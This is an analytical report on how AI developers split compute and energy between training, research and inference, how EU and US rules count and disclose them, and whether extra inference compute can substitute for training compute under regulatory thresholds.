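The most detailed public estimate of a leading laboratory's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports based on documents for investors said that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. They also mentioned a $1 billion charge for research compute, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending on research compute in 2024. Training and research together would then come to $5 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for inference.

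Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released around that time, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the likely length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip. For most other models, it started from an estimate of training compute in FLOP. Denain and Wu put the total for these final training runs at about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

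OpenAI therefore spent almost four times as much on serving its models as on their final training runs. But at the chip speeds assumed above (25% for training and 10% for serving), serving would use only about one and a half times as many FLOP as the final runs.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its compute budget, or $4.5 billion, on small-scale trials of new ideas, synthetic data, basic research, and models it never released. Much of this work is training, but the European rules leave most of it out of a released model's total. Measured by spending, research was therefore the largest omission from OpenAI's training-compute totals that year, well ahead of serving customers.

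The documents date from September 2024, so the estimate relies partly on projections for the rest of the year. The documents also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so $1.8 billion probably understates the total spent on running those models.

Epoch AI has published similar figures for three other companies. The data for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes from press reports. The data for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, comes mainly from the financial documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026.

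| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The figure for Anthropic's inference is less direct than the others. Reports put the company's revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%, and Epoch AI treats the remaining 60% of revenue as the cost of inference. Some of that money may have gone to other costs of serving customers.

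How spending on inference compares with spending on final training runs depends heavily on a company's customers, as MiniMax and Z.ai show. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending over a year, or about $32 million, and 12.3% of Z.ai's, or about $27 million. MiniMax spent slightly more than $32 million on inference in nine months. Z.ai's inference spending over six months was about a third of the $27 million, so its final training runs probably cost more than its inference. The periods for training and inference don't match exactly, and the MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

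### Newer figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's compute spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press figures collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI separately projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If both figures are right, about $7 billion, or 45%, went to other uses, presumably mostly inference. That would be up from 26% in 2024, but the 2025 share is only a rough estimate because it combines a projection with a later total.

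Final training runs may also have become a smaller share of development compute. In the same article, Epoch AI says that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments, probably used more.

Anthropic disclosed more recent figures when it filed to go public in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

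That share for serving is lower than the 40% Epoch AI estimated for 2025, although Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as in the first half of that year. The two percentages may not be comparable, because one comes from press reports and the other from the company's own accounts. Still, the filing doesn't support the idea that customer use is taking over Anthropic's compute budget. Compute spending on research has also grown quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that total compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

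Even at a third of the budget, serving can cost more than the final training runs. Suppose R&D took $6 billion of the $8.9 billion, and final runs took 10% of the R&D spending, as at OpenAI in 2024. The final runs would have cost $600 million, while serving could have cost up to $2.9 billion.

### Token volumes

Some providers publish the number of tokens they process, which avoids having to convert dollars into FLOP. Google said in May 2025 that its products were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the figure at more than 1.3 quadrillion a month, or about 43 trillion a day. OpenAI said the same month that developers were sending 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, or about 8.6 trillion a day.

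The example model's inference compute would match its training compute after 45 trillion tokens. At the rate Google processed tokens in spring 2024, that would have taken more than four months. At Google's October 2025 rate, it would take about a day. At the rate for OpenAI's API, which excludes ChatGPT, it would take a little over five days.

These totals don't show that any one model matched its training compute so quickly. Google spreads its tokens over many models, and the small ones that summarise web pages or sort email may use only a few percent as much compute per token as the example model. Company totals may also include cached tokens, which need almost no compute. But even if those two effects reduced Google's total compute by a factor of 100, it would still match the example training run in a little over three months.

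### The size of evaluations

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by researchers at Princeton University, is one of the larger public evaluations of AI agents. In 2025 its team tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering work such as programming, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000 and produced logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

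If the example model had processed all those tokens, it would have used 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/18,000 of its training compute. The leaderboard team actually divided the work among nine models.

Question-and-answer tests use much less compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. On the example model, even 1.6 million tokens would take 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 28 million of the training compute.

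The price of an evaluation is a poor guide to its compute because prices fall quickly. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a suite of benchmarks, on the cheapest model able to reach a given score. The median estimate was that this cost fell about 73-fold a year. The estimates vary a lot, and one weighted average that excluded an outlier was 27-fold. The cost of testing the newest and largest models may fall much more slowly, since developers tend to give those models longer tasks.

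Developers run many evaluations that they never publish. Suppose the developer of the example model saved 20 checkpoints during training and ran 50 evaluations on each checkpoint, each as large as the one with 1,000 tasks. These thousand evaluations would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2% of the training compute. The developer would need to run 45 times as many evaluations to match the training compute.

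Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed ways to track AI development, including how laboratories allocate their compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That share is a loose upper limit on the compute used for safety testing. If R&D compute cost $6 billion in half a year, 6% would be $360 million.

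At that level, safety work as a whole may cost about as much as a final training run. Evaluations are probably a small part of it. At the chip prices and speeds used above, the evaluation with 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100, so $360 million would pay for more than 300,000 of them. The money presumably also covers research that involves training models. The 6% may exclude tests of ordinary ability, such as coding, so it isn't an upper limit on evaluation as a whole.

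### Which runs rival training

Serving customers is the clearest case of repeated runs using at least as much compute as the training run, at least for widely used models. Token volumes are strong evidence for this, and the spending figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and MiniMax are consistent with it. It isn't true of every developer, as Z.ai shows. A model with few users may never process three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

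Individual evaluations use far less compute than a training run, and so do most single projects. Even the Navier–Stokes effort, with its 10,000 agents, probably used much less compute than training did. All of a developer's evaluations over a model's life might add up to a few percent of its training compute, though no laboratory appears to have published a total.

Reinforcement-learning rollouts fall in between. In the earlier example, a model attempted 100,000 problems 16 times each. If each rollout took 100,000 tokens and the developer went through the whole set 20 times, the model would generate 3.2 trillion tokens. Each token would take 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to learn from, for a total of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This total is 28% of the original training compute, and a quarter of the total is inference. Epoch AI assumed that the additional training for OpenAI's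 first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the models they started from. Erben and colleagues note that newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation. The European and Californian rules already appear to count these rollouts, so counting other runs would not change how the rules treat rollouts.

Internal deployment is harder to estimate because developers publish little about it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion decisions made by AI agents in August 2026. If each decision required 1,000 new tokens, the agents processed a trillion tokens that month. That would be 2% of the example model's training compute, or about 27% in a year at that rate. At 10,000 tokens per decision, internal use would match the training compute in less than five months.

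EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of its R&D compute during the same week in July. This may include experiments that Claude directs as well as running Claude itself, so the share for inference alone could be lower. Either figure would mean that internal deployment used much more compute than evaluation. According to IT之家, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August.

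The totals are very large for a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing capacity of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. If the chips averaged 10% of that speed, OpenAI would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a day, three times the European threshold. If a quarter of this went to serving customers, as in 2024, customer use would reach the American threshold of 10^26 about every two weeks.

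## Energy use and energy reporting

FLOP do not convert to electricity at a fixed rate, because the energy used per operation depends on the chip, how busy it is, how much power goes to cooling, and how many spare machines the operator keeps running for peak hours.

Serving customers usually takes more energy per operation than training, because the chips draw power even while they wait for data from memory. Providers reduce this waste by batching, or processing many users' requests together, so that one read from memory serves them all. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), a study of the energy and memory that AI agents need, cites a benchmark in which energy per answer fell by a factor of about 3.5 as the batch grew from 4 requests to 64.

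### Converting the running example

Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, cooling and power losses. The energy a job uses is its total FLOP divided by the speed each chip actually reaches, multiplied by 1.4 kilowatts.

- Training: at 40% of peak speed, 9 × 10^24 FLOP take 6.25 million chip-hours, or about 8.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
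- Serving: at 10% of peak speed, a day's 2 × 10^23 FLOP take about 556,000 chip-hours, or 0.78 GWh.

After about 11 days, serving has therefore used as much energy as training, although it takes 45 days to perform as many FLOP. This result depends on the ratio between the two utilisation rates (the shares of peak speed that the chips reach).

| Utilisation in training | Utilisation in serving | Days until serving matches training in energy |
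|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 45 |
| 40% | 20% | 23 |
| 40% | 10% | 11 |
| 40% | 5% | 6 |
| 25% | 10% | 18 |

The last row gives 18 days, the same as the earlier cost comparison, because it uses the same rates and assumes a fixed power draw, just as the cost comparison assumed a fixed price per chip-hour.

A chip that is waiting for memory draws less power than one running at full capacity. *Where Should Agents Live?* cites a warning that estimates based on a chip's rated power can exceed measured energy by up to 4.1 times. If the serving chips drew 1 kilowatt each instead of 1.4, serving would use as much energy as training after 16 days.

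The serving estimate is about 0.4 watt-hours (Wh) for 500 tokens, close to published figures for a short chatbot answer, but the training estimate has no similar check.

The 1,000-task evaluation would take about 780 kilowatt-hours at the serving rate, which is roughly what an American home uses in a month and 1/11,000 of the training energy. Running the attempts one at a time could use much more. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, agents working through steps in sequence used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded service. Part of that gap comes from the long histories that agents reread and from chips idling while the agents use other software. Even at 63 times the energy, the evaluation would use about 0.6% of the training energy.

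### What Google and Mistral disclosed

Google has published the most detailed company measurement. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. AI chips accounted for 58% of this, the processors and memory around them for 25%, idle machines for 10%, and cooling and other building overheads for 8%.

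They also calculated a narrower figure to match the method of most earlier studies. Counting only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gave 0.10 Wh. The choice of what to count therefore changed the result by a factor of 2.4 for the same product in the same month.

Even the wider figure leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the internet connection between them and Google. It also covers only text. Its most serious limit for estimating total energy use is that it is a median. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a small share of prompts, such as very long ones, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. A total must include those prompts, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably underestimate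 it.

The French developer Mistral instead used a life-cycle analysis that includes making the hardware. Mistral's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* puts the footprint of the Mistral Large 2 model at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water, as of January 2025 and after 18 months of use. A 400-token reply from the company's assistant, Le Chat, adds 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent, excluding the user's own device.

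Mistral did not publish separate emissions figures for training and use. On its page, it labels the 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training, but also says that the figure is from after 18 months of usage. According to TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?*, training and inference together caused 85.5% of the emissions, or about 17,400 tonnes. At 1.14 grams per reply, about 15 billion replies would produce that much. Without knowing how many replies the model gave, nobody outside Mistral can tell whether inference made up most or very little of the total.

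Mistral has proposed an industry standard that would require companies to disclose the environmental impact of training and the impact per request, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*. Companies could keep inference's share of the total impact internal. That share is the most relevant figure for adding up runs, and it cannot be calculated from the two mandatory figures unless companies also disclose the number of requests.

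### Reasoning models and agents

The energy used by a short chatbot answer is now a poor guide to AI's energy use. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of energy use and adjusted them, where possible, to include server and building overheads. The central figures were 0.34 Wh for a short answer, 4.7 Wh for one from a reasoning model and 150 Wh for a task given to a coding agent.

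The first figure is fairly solid, since five independent estimates for widely used chatbots fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The other two are weaker. The reasoning figure ranges from 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study. The agent figure ranges from 60 to 290 Wh and comes from a single analyst's usage logs, combined with assumed energy per token. Much of that range reflects uncertainty about the energy needed to reread cached text, which no provider discloses. In the running example, a 100,000-token attempt takes about 78 Wh, towards the lower end of the agent range.

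Direct measurements suggest that reasoning uses more energy mostly because it produces longer answers. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, extended thinking produced 21% to 75% more tokens per problem, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%. Token counts are less reliable for comparing different models or ways of running them. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) metered chips while models completed benchmarks and found that the usual proxies for inference cost do not always match patterns in measured energy. Its measurements exclude cooling and the rest of the server.

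Failed attempts also use energy. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a measure that divides the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. If an agent needs four attempts at 150 Wh each to fix one bug, the fix uses 600 Wh. This measure also aggregates energy use, but only across attempts at one set of goals.

### The split between training and inference

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, concludes in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the balance of AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", but gives no percentage. Google's own figure, from a 2022 paper by Patterson and colleagues cited in the study of open-weight models, is that inference used about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy. That figure predates the mass use of chatbots.

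The IEA's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the spending figures showing that OpenAI and Anthropic spent more on research and development than on serving customers. Both could be true, because research budgets include a lot of inference, such as generating synthetic data, and the IEA's conclusion covers companies that run AI in search engines and other large products. The comparison between training and inference also depends on whether "training" means the final run or all the work behind a model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, a study of the speech model Moshi, includes early experiments, failed runs and debugging in the model's footprint. Leaving these out makes inference look larger by comparison.

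The IEA calculates that ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, less than 1% of the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. Most of the new capacity that AI companies are planning must therefore be for something other than simple text queries, perhaps training, video or agents. None of the companies that publish per-query figures has said how it will divide that capacity, so outsiders know little about how it will be used.

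### Reporting on models in the European Union

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (European Parliament and Council, *Annex XI*, 2024). Providers who don't know the figure may base an estimate on the computational resources used. The requirement applies to each model, and the annex does not specify whether the figure includes energy used after release.

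The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, counts inference as part of a model's energy consumption but requires an energy figure, in megawatt-hours, only for training. For inference, signatories record only the FLOP for a benchmark task of their choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens. According to a footnote, inference energy also depends on factors other than the model, so signatories record only the part that depends on the model.

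In the running example, the provider would enter 8.8 × 10^3 megawatt-hours for training and 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP for 100,000 tokens. Both entries would be the same whether the model had ten users or 100 million. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the entries only on request, and the Code does not require providers to publish them.

The Code also lets a provider write "N/A" for training energy if it can't estimate it because a compute or hardware supplier has withheld critical information. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the point, with a first meeting due by 20 March 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity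 on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

Lagodinsky seems to have the stronger argument. The same form requires the provider to give its training compute to two significant figures. A provider that knows the FLOP and the type of chip can make the same rough conversion as above. The result might be wrong by a factor of two, but Annex XI of the Act allows an energy estimate based on compute.

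*AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a paper on the Act's climate provisions, proposes interpreting the Act to cover the energy used for inference. It recommends reporting cumulative energy use at the server level and giving the public access to the results. Of the proposals here, this comes closest to adding up deployment runs.

A European Commission consultation that closed in May 2026 asked how to measure the energy used in both AI training and inference, and the results may feed into an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Article 40 of the AI Act, as quoted by the French communications regulator Arcep (2025), calls for technical standards on the energy that high-risk AI systems use over their lifecycle, but for general-purpose models it mentions only "energy-efficient development".

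### Reporting on data centres

Other energy rules apply to buildings. According to the European Commission, the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires public reporting by data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts. About 360 of the chips in the running example would reach that level. The reports cover inference because they count all the electricity used in the building. However, the Commission's dashboard presents the results in aggregate, so readers can't see how much electricity went to AI or to any one model.

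On 2 July 2026, the Commission also published a revised draft of a mandatory sustainability rating and label for data centres (Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*). The rating and label too would apply to the facility.

The United States is moving towards similar reporting. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, starting in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that 1,400 filers are expected and that comments are due by 26 January 2027.

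A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), describes two other federal measures. A bill that Congress passed on 1 December would make the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, an existing electricity reporting form. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a proposal requiring utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. Both measures apply to sites and their grid connections. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois instead apply to developers and their models, but their main duties concern catastrophic risk rather than electricity.

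None of these energy rules produces a total for a company. If a developer rents chips in 12 data centres, its energy use appears in 12 facility reports, each of which also covers other customers. The developer also fills in a form for each model, but the form doesn't include how much the model is used.

### Adding up environmental harm

Adding up runs is easier to justify for energy than for dangerous capability, because emissions accumulate even when the runs are unrelated. Training compute is only a proxy for risk, while electricity use is much more closely tied to the harm from emissions. A thousand unrelated evaluations the size of the running example would use about 780 megawatt-hours. At the American average of 369 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 290 tonnes, regardless of who ran them or what the models could do.

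Small runs can add up to a large load. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A billion short chatbot answers a day need about 14 megawatts. But if a billion people each gave ten tasks a day to coding agents and asked for 20 short answers, they would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2026. This is a rough illustration because the agent figure is the least certain. Efficiency is also improving quickly. Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year.

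A worldwide energy total is still an imperfect measure of harm, because emissions depend on where the electricity comes from. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) found that the electricity used by 403 large American facilities was 52% more carbon-intensive than the national average. Training the example model would cause about 3,200 tonnes of CO2 on average American electricity and 4,900 tonnes on the electricity those facilities used. Reported emissions also depend on the accounting method. In 2024, emissions from Google's electricity averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour based on the grids it used, but 94 grams after the company deducted the clean energy it bought.

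Strain on the grid is even more local. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but the IEA puts their share at 20% to 30% in some of the areas where they cluster. In Oregon, their share rose from about 3% to 23% in a decade, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). A company can add its electricity use in Oregon to its use in Frankfurt to work out its costs, but the two sites don't strain the same power lines. Totals for grid planning therefore have to cover a single grid, and planners need to know peak demand as well as annual use.

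One objection is that facility meters already total the energy used for training, evaluation and answering customers' questions. They count each kilowatt-hour once, so the earlier problem of a synthetic dataset that counts towards five models doesn't arise. The meter reading is enough for a carbon tax or a charge for upgrading the grid.

Meters don't show which model or use consumed the electricity, though, and some decisions depend on that. A planner might expect a training run to end after three months but customer demand to keep growing, and so needs to know how much electricity each uses. A business choosing between two AI services can't compare their energy use from the electricity bill of a building that also houses other customers' computers. The missing detail also makes national forecasts harder. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026)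 estimates that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The estimate is based on equipment shipments and models of each device's power use, rather than records of how operators use the machines.

Google's study shows that a company can fill much of this gap when it runs its own data centres. Google matched each model to the computing jobs and machines that served it, measured their power, and added idle time and building overheads. A developer that rents its chips would need its supplier's help, and someone would have to decide how to divide the energy used by shared and idle machines. These difficulties are reasons to standardise the breakdown, but they don't make the facility total less reliable.

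The energy argument for counting accumulated runs supports reporting energy by model and use, but gives little support for a new legal trigger based on those runs, because regulators already have a simpler trigger. They can use a site's power capacity, which the operator knows before the first run starts.

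## Whether repeated runs make a model more capable

Emissions add up across unrelated runs, but ability does not. Ten thousand AI agents can each handle a different customer's refund, or they can all work on one problem for 88 hours, as OpenAI's agents did with the Navier–Stokes equations. Both might take the same number of operations, but only agents working together can solve a problem that a single run could not. In either case, the developer could also use the agents' output to train its next model.

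A raw FLOP total combines these three uses. The second premise in the case for adding up runs is that their compute raises capability or risk as training compute does. Whether this is true depends on the use.

### Many separate uses

Answering questions does not change a model's parameters, so extra inference compute "improves only the current query", according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning.

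Separate runs of a model add output without making it more capable. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the example of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses another 10^26 to run. If the developer runs twice as many copies, total compute rises from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model does twice as much work of the same quality.

More output can still mean more harm. If one answer in a billion causes a serious accident, a service that gives a billion answers a day will cause about one accident a day, while a service a tenth of the size will cause about three a month. But this risk depends on the number of answers and what they are about, and FLOP are a poor measure of both. A long holiday itinerary may take 100 times as many operations as a short, wrong answer about which cleaning products are safe to mix. A regulator worried about exposure would learn more from the number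 of users.

### A lot of compute on one task

Extra inference can improve performance when it all goes into one task. A model can reason at length, writing out intermediate steps and correcting its mistakes before it answers. It can make many attempts, and someone can pick the best one. Several agents can divide a problem and check each other's work.

Repeated attempts are the easiest of these to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

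1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost always will. If the chance is one in a million, even 1,000 attempts will produce a success only 0.1% of the time. Training largely determines the chance per attempt, so repeated runs help most with tasks the model can already do occasionally. In the simplified mathematical model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), more training also makes results improve faster with extra attempts, up to a point. Before that point, the best split of a fixed budget gives training a larger share than it would without this effect.

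A correct attempt is also of little use if nobody can recognise it. Automatic tests can check 10,000 candidate programs, but a company can't try out 10,000 business strategies. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a mathematical model in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. In this model, extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

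Using more compute per task also reduces the number of tasks that a given set of chips can handle. At 10^15 FLOP per answer, 10^24 FLOP a day is enough for a billion ordinary answers. The same compute could instead support 100,000 tasks that each use 10,000 times as much. A service running these larger tasks may be able to do things that one giving ordinary answers cannot, even though both use the same total compute per day.

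Whether repeated runs make a model more capable matters for misuse because someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs a few very good answers rather than many ordinary ones. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if performance improves with more inference, more models can reach the level such a person needs.

### Ord's exchange rate

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, had earlier proposed a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

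Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The inference term is the increase in compute used on a given task, not the total for all of a model's users. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The rule gives a similar figure of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The model's training compute is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one, but its effective compute exceeds both.

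A plain sum of training and inference compute gives very different results. The table assumes 10^15 FLOP for an ordinary answer.

| Use of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Training plus inference | Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| One task with 10,000 times the usual inference | 1.00001 × 10^24 | about 6 × 10^26 |
| A billion ordinary answers a day for 1,000 days | about 10^27 | 10^24 |

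The demanding task adds only one part in 100,000 to the sum. The popular chatbot's sum reaches 10^27 FLOP and keeps growing for as long as people use it, although its answers are no better than on the day it launched. Forethought similarly argues that a model used to answer a single question could generate trillions of tokens, as many as its developer trained it on, before the overall compute budget changed noticeably.

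Ord's rule is better suited to the question, but a regulator couldn't apply it to a total. It needs the inference used on each task and a baseline for normal use. (Ord also objects to thresholds based on use because they regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself.)

The exchange rate is also very uncertain. Ord keeps the example in his later report but says that ten times the inference can be equivalent to 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, and that performance often stops improving after inference grows by a few orders of magnitude. With 10,000 times the inference, the equivalent pre-training compute ranges from roughly 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, even if performance never levels off.

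Ord cites *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. They examined several techniques and estimated how much extra inference could replace a given amount of training.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference per task | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
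| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Ord's example uses 10,000 times the inference to cut training compute by a factor of 1,000. Villalobos and Atkinson expected savings that large only in the third row, and had seen them only in coding problems and formal mathematics. Even there, they thought it would take at least 100,000 times the inference. At their rates, 10,000 times the inference would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is still above the American threshold, but only for tasks where answers are easy to check.

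The rate at which search can replace training can change even within one game. Villalobos and Atkinson trained programs of various sizes to play Hex, a board game, and varied how far each program searched ahead. Weak programs needed about 40 times more search to make up for 10 times less training, while strong programs needed about 13 times more search to make up for 40 times less training. Near perfect play, more search no longer made up for less training.

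Ord argues that developers are pushing back the point where performance levels off, and cites OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much one model would gain from 10,000 times as much inference compute. In the chart that Forethought reproduces, the versions of o3 scored between 76% and 88%, while o1 scored between 25% and 32%. Scores therefore differed much more between models than between settings of the same model.

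### What recent evaluations show

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis uses newer data. It responds to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The ban would fail if extra inference could make a permitted model as dangerous as a prohibited one.

The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and most of the training-compute figures come from Epoch AI. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (questions from many disciplines), and a test of reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and then repeated both steps for models with different amounts of training compute.

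Models from every release period scored higher with more tokens, but their scores then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher for the same number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute limits how much inference can achieve, so thresholds based on training compute remain useful.

The main numerical example, the GPQA Diamond comparison mentioned earlier, contains an error. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but it is a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude, but the correct one means that replacing training with inference took less extra inference compute than the post says.

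Making up for less training compute probably took a smaller increase in FLOP than in tokens, because smaller models use fewer operations per token. If the models followed the Chinchilla ratio, those with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third as many parameters and would need only 4.6 times as many FLOP (0.66 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. This adjustment depends on the models, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that parameter ratio, the smaller models would need ten times as many FLOP.

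The comparison also uses the best models in each group, which differ in age and training methods, so these figures don't measure what a developer would get by giving one model more tokens. If the best small models were newer than the best large ones, some of the apparent benefit of inference would come from better training methods.

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. It also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. According to the appendix, each of these gains was estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

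A threshold on training compute can fail even if models with more training do better at any given token budget. A small model using many tokens can match a large one using few, as in the GPQA example. If a regulator sets the threshold at a level of ability it considers dangerous, a model below the threshold could reach that level with enough inference. The most capable systems would still be those with large amounts of both training and inference compute.

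Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling with filtering, the technique behind the largest trade-offs in the 2023 study. Scores may not level off with that technique, or may do so only with much more inference. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time, so today's limit on useful inference may not last.

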